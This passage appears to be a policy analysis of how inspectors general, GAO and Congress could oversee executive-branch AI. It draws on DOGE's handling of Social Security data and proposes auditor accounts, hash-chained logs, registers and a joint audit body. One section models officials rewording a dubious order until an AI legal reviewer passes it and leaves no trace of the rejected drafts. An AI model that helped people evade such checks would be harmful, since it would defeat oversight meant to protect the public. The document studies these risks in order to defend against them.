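4. Those few may be the only ones who understand what it is doing, so Congress, the courts and auditors learn of an abuse too late or never.

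O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter defend much of this in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026). They point out that the public learned of the torture at Abu Ghraib, and of the secret history of the Vietnam War in the Pentagon Papers, because insiders disclosed them. Officials also have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law and may face prosecution under a later president if they obey an illegal order, while software has neither incentive. They add that AI could act too quickly for a court to stop it.

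In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would use it to check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on matters the president had never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or the labeling of organic food.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks the greater power would come from sending information up to the president. He describes a single model in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents for State, Defense, Treasury and other departments, each connected to its own data. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks presidents will inevitably use such a model. He wants people to plan for it and does not call for a ban.

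These two designs would inform different people. Rozenshtein's model would carry the president's preferences into a permit office, but the president would learn nothing about the permit. With DiNapoli's, the president would learn a great deal about the agencies, but the agencies might never see the model's advice. Most current rules on government AI wouldn't protect the agencies, since those rules come from executive orders and agency directives that don't legally bind a president. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act could cover some of the model's prompts and outputs.

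### What insiders saw at Social Security

The argument starts from the claim that officials notice abuse and report it. Events at Social Security are a good test of that claim, although they involved databases rather than AI.

Social Security's Numident file holds personal information on everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. In August 2025 the public learned that Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, had alleged in a complaint that officials tied to DOGE put a live copy of the file in a cloud environment outside the usual oversight. According to CPO Magazine's account of the complaint, a review rated the request "high risk", and in late June infrastructure staff could not oversee or audit the environment. The Senate minority staff reported that even Borges lacked the access that DOGE employees had. They also obtained an internal assessment that put the likelihood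 of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect" at between 35 and 65 percent.

Insiders therefore knew about the copy, how risky their colleagues considered it and who couldn't check it. Overseers who relied on official channels were worse informed. Social Security officials had told Senate staff things about DOGE's security practices that contradicted the whistleblowers' accounts. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's annual security audit, *The Social Security Administration’s Information Security Program and Practices* (2025), assessed the agency-wide program as of July 31, about a month after the infrastructure staff's discovery. An agency could do well on such a broad assessment even if its own staff couldn't see into one environment.

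The agency denied Borges's allegations, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*, a news report posted by Rep. Larson's office (2026). Then, in January 2026, the Justice Department filed a notice correcting what it had told a federal court about DOGE's access. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions suing the agency, sent the full notice to the appeals court. The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations corrected in the notice, five of them from statements by Social Security officials.

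In another disclosure in June, a former senior official alleged that the administration had discussed classifying millions of living people as dead to pressure immigrants to leave (Bramwell, 2026, *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push*). FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) gives the number as 2.7 million.

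| Event | Who brought it to light | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| A live copy of the Numident in a cloud environment | Borges and other insiders | The January notice did not address it. The agency says it found no evidence of a leak. |
| Data shared through Cloudflare, an unapproved outside server, from March 7 to 17, 2025 | The agency's review of its records | The agency admits it, but can't tell what the team shared or whether the data is still there. |
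| An emailed file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, with copies to two DOGE staff outside the agency | The agency's review of its records | The agency admits the email, but can't open the file. |
| An agreement on voter data with a group that wanted to overturn state election results | The agency, during an unrelated review | The agency admits it, but says it has no evidence that the group received any data. |
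| A proposal to list 2.7 million living people as dead | A former senior official | It remains an allegation. The commissioner had not answered two senators' questions about it by late July 2026. |

To look for a leak to the voter group, the agency ran an electronic search, manually reviewed a year of emails and made forensic copies of the computers involved, according to Commissioner Bisignano's (2026) letter to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman. His assurance about the cloud copy is harder to assess. He told the same senator there was no evidence that anyone had "accessed, leaked, hacked, or shared" the Numident without authorization, according to the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE*. If his infrastructure staff really couldn't audit the copy, they might have had no evidence even if someone had taken the data.

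#### Who noticed what

Staff learned about the cloud copy because the DOGE team had to request it and other people had to review the request. The team needed no outside help with the Cloudflare links or the voter agreement, and the agency found no sign that anyone outside the team knew of the agreement. Agency reviewers discovered both from records more than six months later. Bisignano identified the person who signed the agreement as the agency's acting chief information officer, a job that put him in a good position to avoid questions. He left in June 2025.

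This supports the claim that officials report abuse when it needs their help. It also fits the fear that AI could remove witnesses by making their help unnecessary. But the Cloudflare links show that people with enough access can avoid witnesses without any AI, and that records can expose what witnesses miss. Witnesses are still needed for plans that officials only discuss. A database log would contain nothing about the proposal to declare people dead, so someone who heard the discussion had to report it.

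The agency's leaders seem to have known less than either the DOGE team or the whistleblowers. A judge restricted the team's access on March 20, 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that June. On March 24, the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, told the court that the agency had revoked the team's access to personal data. Two days later, the agency gave an employee on the team access to ten sets of database tables containing personal data, which the employee never used and the agency revoked on April 2. A second grant lasted from April 9 to June 11, and the agency doesn't know whether the employee viewed any personal data. According to the notice, officials believed their statements when they made them, which would mean that the head of the agency didn't know who could open its most sensitive files.

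Congress got no better information from his successor. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden asked in November 2025 for an update on a promised review of the agency's databases. According to FedScoop, the agency assured them in January that its data was secure, days before the Justice Department filed its corrections. In July the senators complained that the agency's answers over 14 months had "either been unresponsive or later disproved by SSA's own admissions".

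The Social Security Administration later argued that the case was moot because it no longer had a DOGE team (*Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted*, 2026). Judge Hollander (2026) denied the motion in an *Order* of June 26. Closing a team doesn't reveal what it did with the data, and some of its members had taken other jobs at the agency.

### Can AI replace the witnesses?

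Rozenshtein gives a real but modest example of AI replacing officials. In January 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign, and DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. It later used AI to assess whether employees' accounts of their week described essential work. If staff had read the replies instead, they might have objected to the project or told a reporter about it. Meta had no chance to object, because anyone can run Llama on their own computers.

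Sorting email is a much smaller task than running Social Security, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch worked by May 2026, though they expect it to. Their claim about obedience also describes only what happens by default. They ask whether developers could design government AI to comply with court orders, or even to report abuses to Congress on its own. But the White House would have to agree to buy such a system, and its rules for national security vendors suggest it would not.

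Officials may become less willing to report problems even if AI never replaces them. A 2026 rule that Caputo describes lets the government move career officials into "Schedule Policy/Career" posts, where they serve at will and can't appeal a dismissal. An official in one of these posts who has also seen the President remove 18 inspectors general has good reason to hesitate before reporting a problem.

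### The elected president's claim

Many lawyers would say that a president should control the executive branch, because the Constitution vests executive power in one person, whom the whole country elects. On this view, a civil servant who quietly delays a lawful policy is overruling the voters, and an AI that carries it out faithfully is an improvement. The Supreme Court further strengthened presidential control on June 29, 2026, when it overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from removal. Despite their worries, O'Keefe and colleagues also see significant benefits in helping a president carry out an agenda.

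Rozenshtein argues that winning an election does not justify a president's control of every decision. If it did, he says, an AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democracy, which he considers absurd. In his view, the slowness, professional independence and dissent that frustrate presidents also protect the country from tyranny.

The democratic argument is convincing for lawful policy, and Rozenshtein gives friction too much credit, since it can block a good policy as easily as a bad one. But a right to direct an agency doesn't include a right to hide what it does from Congress, which voters also elect and which wrote the Privacy Act. Central control also doesn't guarantee that an elected official, or even someone they appointed, is making the decision. Dudek was running Social Security and didn't know what the DOGE team was doing. If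 a model predicted the president's view on organic labels, no elected official would have made the decision.

### Silos and records

Separate systems can hide abuse too, as the warrantless surveillance program and Sam Ervin's survey of federal data banks showed. By Borges's account, the Numident copy was a new separate system inside the agency that only the DOGE team could see into. Connecting it to the agency's normal monitoring would have made it easier to check.

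Caputo goes further and argues that AI could make government easier to oversee than it has been for decades. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which difficult problems require experts, whose work judges, legislators and the public then struggle to follow. Courts and Congress responded by requiring more procedure, which also became hard to follow. Revising one number in the standard for fine-particle air pollution recently took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks agencies could use AI to process material on that scale, and their overseers could use it to search the same record for weak assumptions.

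He proposes three legal changes to make this work:

- Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system behind a decision, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changed the rule a system applies would require a new public process.
- Courts would give more deference to agencies that had properly audited their AI.

The woman whose payment stopped would probably benefit. With a good dossier, her agency's inspector general could find the version of the AI system that rated her claim and see how the agency had tested it on mismatched names. A human examiner might have left only a two-line note in her file, and nobody can rerun an examiner's decision to check it.

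A complete technical record can still leave out the reason for a decision. If an official lowered a fraud threshold to punish a group of claimants, the dossier might record only the new threshold and a plausible explanation. Caputo's dossier also depends on people working inside the official system, and the DOGE team went outside it when it used Cloudflare. Courts may also reject AI's part in a decision even if the agency documented it. In *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, Jordan Ascher concludes from the *Learned Societies* ruling that plans to hand regulatory decisions to language models are misguided and won't work.

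### What the next government inherits

Good records and clear rules may also help a later government that wants to abuse them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this risk mathematically. Many government actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. An agency that uses AI needs a consistent way to review these disputed actions, so it builds a procedure that either passes or flags each one. The next government inherits the procedure and can study which actions it passes.

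Suppose an AI reviewer flags a disputed order 90 percent of the time, and officials can reword the order and resubmit it. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in 20 would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Officials who learned from each rejection would probably need fewer attempts. A human lawyer who received 20 versions of the same dubious order would realize that officials were trying to get it past review, and might tell someone.

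In Peterson's model, auditing and standard rules reduce risk at first because they deter obvious violations. After that, standardizing the rules further can increase the risk because it makes them easier for a government acting in bad faith to learn. Later governments may also find the system hard to dismantle because so much work depends on it. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a related complaint from the opposite political direction, that automation is making the bureaucracy impossible to fire.

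Peterson's results come from assumptions about how governments behave, not from data on real ones, and he doesn't conclude that agencies should avoid audits or standard rules. The risk he describes would probably be greater on a shared platform. If 40 agencies used the same reviewer, officials who found a wording that passed in one agency could try it in the other 39. If the platform kept only the version that passed, an auditor would find an approved order with complete paperwork and no trace of the 19 rejected drafts.

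## Arrangements that would keep auditors' access

An auditor can find the 19 rejected drafts of a dubious order only if the platform kept them and the auditor can open its logs. Five arrangements would make that more likely: standing accounts for auditors, logs that nobody can alter without being noticed, a joint audit body, registers with a restricted section, and agreements that make auditors' access a condition of joining a platform. Versions of all five already exist, though rarely for AI.

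### Standing accounts

A standing account lets an auditor log in to a system and read its records without asking each time. USAi has no role for auditors, but GSA could add one with read-only access to logs, settings, permissions and version histories. Each inspector general would see their own agency's environment, GSA's inspector general would see the operator's records, and GAO could see both.

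Auditors lose much time without such accounts. States hold the records of unemployment claims, and in 2020 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General had to subpoena every state agency twice to get them. Thompson Grants' *DOL OIG Seeks Easier Access to Data for UI Audits* reported that the office needed about four months to collect the data from all 54 agencies and make sure it was complete and usable. The office then identified about $13.4 billion in potentially fraudulent benefits. Direct access wouldn't have saved all four months, because the data would still have needed cleaning. But GSA deletes its staff's USAi prompts after 30 days, so auditors who had to wait four months for those prompts would get them too late.

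Standing access also lets auditors look for problems they don't yet suspect. Before ICE cut off the Homeland Security inspector general, his office used ICE's main enforcement database to decide what to audit next. His investigators also had standing access to a database of people eligible to see classified information, according to the letter that Peters released. They could look someone up without telling the department whom they were investigating. The department revoked that access in September 2025.

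AI strengthens the case for frequent checks. Bill English, the chief AI officer in GSA's inspector general's office, said annual assessments are no longer enough for systems that can change significantly within weeks or months (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*). He was talking about agencies' own reviews, but an auditor who looks once a year would miss the same changes.

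The main objection is security, because every account is another login an intruder could steal. A GAO account that could open prompts from 40 agencies would be especially valuable to a foreign spy. Officials also make mistakes with permissions, as GAO found with a DOGE employee's access to Treasury's payment systems. GSA could reduce both risks by giving auditors permanent access to settings, versions and usage counts, and opening the prompts only after an auditor enters a case number. This would also give some privacy to people whose details are in the prompts.

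Auditors also need protection from the system's operator. CIA employees, for example, searched the part of a CIA network set aside for Senate staff who were investigating the agency. The record of an auditor's searches should go to the auditor's own office. If the operator held the record, a rule against reading it might not be enough, because the operator's technicians run the servers.

Agencies can also easily close auditors' accounts. Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Kristi Noem as Homeland Security secretary, has encouraged staff to cooperate with the inspector general, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem’s Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping DHS Purge*, but another secretary could discourage them from doing so. Since the law doesn't mention logins, Congress would have to amend it to stop an agency from closing an auditor's account.

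An auditor with an account on an agency's system can read documents without the agency vetting and redacting them first. Without that access, an auditor may receive many records and still not see everything. In 2015, an FBI official told senators that the bureau had given its inspector general nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 emails in a year. POGO's *All Means All* reports that Senator Grassley answered that "mathematically, all of those don't equal A-L-L". The Justice Department and other agencies had been vetting and redacting sensitive documents before inspectors general saw them.

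### Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed

An auditor with an account can read a log but may not be able to tell whether someone has edited it. GAO relied on the labor board's own sign-in logs when it found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the board's systems. Nothing suggests that the board altered those logs, but GAO's finding would have been stronger if it could have ruled that out.

A hash function can provide this assurance. It turns any text into a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. A system can use hashes to protect a log as follows:

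1. It calculates a hash of the first entry.
2. It combines each new entry with the previous hash and calculates a new hash from the two together.
3. Every day, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the agency.
4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain from the log and compares the result with the hash held outside.

A toy version computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the entries are fraud scores, and the agency must review any claim that scores above 70. It pays a claim with a score of 72 without reviewing it, and an official later changes the score to 68 to hide this.

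| Entry | Original score | Original code | Score after the change | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 41 | 45 | 41 | 17 |
| 3 | 66 | 81 | 66 | 85 |

The official changed only the first entry, but every later code changed too. An auditor who had received the code 81 on the day would know that somebody had altered the log.

In the toy version, the official could hide the change by also changing the third score to 62, which brings the last code back to 81. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. But an operator who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The new chain would be consistent, so the auditor needs the hash held outside the operator's control to detect the change.

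The outside body could hold either a full copy of the log or only its hashes. Hashes reveal very little, but nobody can use them to recover a deleted prompt. In the running example, the operator had deleted the model's answer before the inspector general received the complaint. A hash would help prove that an answer had existed, while a full copy would show what it was.

Full copies of text are cheap to store. A platform that handled a million exchanges a day at 8 kilobytes each would produce about 3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Privacy is the more serious objection, because an intruder could steal years of prompts instead of a month's. The platform could encrypt the outside copy so that only the agency's inspector general had the key. Even hashes can expose private data. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer could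 quickly hash them all and find the match, unless the system added random text to each entry before hashing it.

The web already relies on public logs that use linked hashes. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and the companies that issue certificates record them in these logs. In 2015 Google discovered from one of these logs that a company owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google could find the certificate only because the issuer had logged it. Google's Chrome browser now generally rejects public certificates that aren't logged, so issuers have a strong reason to log them.

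Agencies would need a similar reason, because a hash can't show that an event went unlogged or that an entry was false when it was written. The files that the DOGE team at Social Security shared through Cloudflare would probably not have appeared in the agency's own log, however well it was protected.

Without such evidence, Congress has to rely on promises. In a November letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), ranking member Bennie Thompson gave Mullin a week to promise in writing that the department had not destroyed or modified records and would not do so. Willfully destroying federal records is punishable by up to three years in prison, but a prosecutor first has to learn that records are missing. If the committee had held hashes of the department's logs, it could have checked the claim that they had not been destroyed or modified.

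### One audit body for shared systems

When agencies share a system, each inspector general has a right to only part of the evidence. Congress faced a similar problem in March 2020, when people could cheat several relief programs at once, so it created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee. Its members remain inspectors general of their own agencies but share data and analysts. According to the committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), it had 19 members, 25 employees and 41 contractors in March 2026. Its analytics center held more than a billion records from 70 sources.

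The committee investigated Blueacorn, a company that processed pandemic loans, and its analysts mapped hidden connections among borrowers. The number of possible suspects rose from 210 to 1,596, and the estimated fraud from $13.6 million to $111.5 million. Blueacorn's two founders each received ten years in prison.

The director of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee told Congress in January 2026 that the committee's work had recovered over $500 million, according to its *PRAC Executive Director Testifies on the Use of Innovative Tools* (2026). The committee had earlier said it had recovered far more than its total funding. It shares credit for the recoveries, because about $262 million came from a pension program whose own inspector general worked on the cases. GAO estimated in 2024 that keeping the committee's analytics center could bring the government $1 billion or more a year,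 according to MeriTalk's *PRAC Calls on Congress for Permanence Amid PACE Success*.

This record shows that inspectors general can analyze data from many agencies together. It is weaker evidence that they could audit those agencies' AI, because the committee mostly investigates outsiders who cheat the government. Agencies have good reason to help with those investigations, but less reason to help auditors find faults in the agencies' own systems.

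A similar committee could still help inspectors general oversee shared AI. In the running example, the two inspectors general could each obtain their own agency's records, and the committee's analysts would examine both sets. A small inspector general's office wouldn't have to hire its own AI specialists. Congress would have to create this committee or expand the existing one, which covers pandemic spending and programs funded by a large 2025 budget law.

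#### When auditors build the system

The pandemic committee also plans to use its own AI, the Fraud Prevention Engine, to screen applications before the government pays. The engine can review about 20,000 applications a second, or 5 million in just over four minutes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of those 5 million, 50,000 people or businesses could face a delay.

The committee's chair, William Kirk, is also SBA's inspector general. If SBA used the engine and stopped a legitimate loan, his office might have to audit a tool that his committee had built. GAO could audit the engine instead, as long as the committee kept the logs and gave GAO access.

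The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee also joined a new National Fraud Detection Center in August 2026, according to its *PRAC Joins National Fraud Detection Center to Strengthen Governmentwide Antifraud Efforts* (2026). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* describes the center as "prosecutor-led". An inspector general who helps prosecutors choose targets will find it harder to judge independently whether those choices were fair.

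There is still a good argument for letting auditors help prevent fraud. Miller (2026), in *Statement on the Creation of the National Fraud Detection Center*, complained that the center finds fraud after the money is gone. She says Treasury's system for checking payments prevented, detected or recovered $11.7 billion in fraud and improper payments in a year, up from $652 million two years before. Inspectors general know many of the warning signs such systems need. They could publish those signs and let the agencies build and run the models, which would leave the inspectors general freer to audit the results.

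#### Money and survival

The committee was due to close in September 2025. Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025) reported that Congress had extended it to 2034 and given it $88 million. Two months later, OMB withheld money from both the committee and the joint council of inspectors general. Collins and Grassley (2025) asked OMB what legal authority it had for this. OMB then released $5 million, enough for the committee to operate for one quarter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *OMB Releases $5 Million for PRAC Following Push by Grassley, Collins*.

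If the committee spent $5 million every quarter, $88 million would last about four and a half years, until early 2030. The committee would need more money to keep operating until 2034. OMB would also have more influence over a single audit body than over dozens of separate offices, since it could stop audits of every shared system by withholding one budget.

### Registers with a restricted part

An audit body still needs to know which systems exist. The federal AI inventory has an unpublished part, which agencies send to OMB, but GAO and congressional committees have to ask for it. A register could instead give them automatic access to its unpublished part.

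The European Union's AI Act creates a register of this kind for high-risk AI. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can open. Under the act as passed in 2024, these entries will also contain less than public ones, such as those for software that screens job applicants. The developer of a police system doesn't have to register what data the system uses or how it works, and the police force using it doesn't have to add summaries of its impact assessments. Supervisors can ask for more documents, but an American version would help auditors more if the restricted entries were the more detailed ones.

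The EU has also delayed the rules that the register depends on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for these high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers migration. Older government systems, such as the Dutch probation tool OXREC, can have until August 2030 to comply. The EU register therefore can't yet show whether a restricted section works.

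The Netherlands has had a public national register of government algorithms since 2022, but when the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in 2024, only about 5 percent of them were in it. Agencies had no general legal duty to use the register. The American inventory, which the law requires, is much more complete, but auditors still found tools missing from it.

A shared platform could make a register more complete with little extra work. Each application that sends requests to USAi needs a digital key. GSA could issue keys only to applications with a register number, and check every month that the keys in use match the register. This wouldn't cover an employee who starts using the ordinary chat window for a high-impact task, since that doesn't require a new key.

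Officials could also use a restricted section to hide embarrassing systems. Publishing the number of restricted entries for each agency would reveal a sudden increase without identifying the systems. Auditors could then check whether each entry needed to be secret.

### Access as a condition of joining

GSA could add terms such as these to the memorandum of understanding that each agency signs to join USAi:

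- The partner's inspector general can see GSA's records of the partner's use of the platform.
- Neither agency deletes relevant logs once an auditor has opened a case.
- Both agencies run test cases when GAO asks.

The first term would fill the biggest gap in the law on inspectors general, who can currently ask for another agency's records but cannot demand them. The third would settle whether GAO can demand tests as well as documents. Neither would add much work for a small agency, because GSA could write the terms once for all agencies.

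But these terms would be hard to enforce. A court is unlikely to settle a dispute between two agencies over a memorandum. If GSA refused to share its records, the partner could leave the platform, but leaving would hurt its own staff and wouldn't produce the records. If a partner refused, GSA would have to expel a paying customer to enforce the terms.

The Labor Department tried making federal grants to states conditional on its inspector general having access to their unemployment data, but the government later canceled the grants, according to Nextgov's *Labor seeks to require confidential unemployment data from states* (2025). The inspector general's office still called barriers to the data a "significant concern".

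The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation (UC) Program; Data Availability*, a rule proposed in August 2025, would require disclosure of confidential unemployment data for oversight and audits. This comes closer to a permanent condition, since a requirement in a regulation wouldn't end when a grant does. Andrew Stettner, who worked on unemployment insurance in the Biden administration, told Nextgov that it was legitimate for the inspector general to use the data to help prosecute fraud across several states.

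The proposal covers "Federal officials", not just auditors, so a rule written to help an inspector general could also give program managers more personal data, much as the 2025 order on information silos did. A condition for a shared AI platform should name the auditors who get access and limit what they may do with the records.

Congress could also refuse to fund a shared platform until auditors can open its logs. Lawmakers would have to keep renewing that condition, though, because conditions in yearly spending laws can lapse. When Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, reported his access problems to Congress in March 2026, he cited a spending law whose reporting provisions were technically no longer in effect. He said he had an "inherent obligation" to report anyway, but another inspector general might not have done so.

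### Scores against the four conditions

These scores assume that each arrangement works as intended:

| Arrangement | Knows of the system | Has a right to evidence | Can obtain and interpret it | Can report safely and be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing accounts | Partly | No | Mostly | No |
| Protected logs with an outside copy | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Joint audit body | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
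| Register with a restricted part | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Access as a condition of joining | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

Standing accounts are marked "no" for rights because they only make an existing right easier to use. The arrangements work better together. In the case of the stopped benefit payment, the inspector general could find the tool in the register, use the joining agreement to get GSA's records, and read the deleted answer in the outside copy. The vendor would still have to explain what had changed in the model.

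These arrangements can't force an agency to cooperate. The White House ignored GAO's requests for DOGE records, MeriTalk reported, and it could also refuse to open an account. But an agency can block a request by not replying, while it has to act to close a working account. Cuffari could tell Congress exactly when the department had revoked his office's access to two databases. A committee can ask who ordered a revocation and why, which is harder when a request just goes unanswered.

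The last condition is the hardest to meet because a President can still remove an inspector general under any of these arrangements. An outside copy of the logs would at least preserve the evidence after a removal. If GAO held that copy and its own key to it, Congress could have the evidence examined even if the next inspector general never asked for it.
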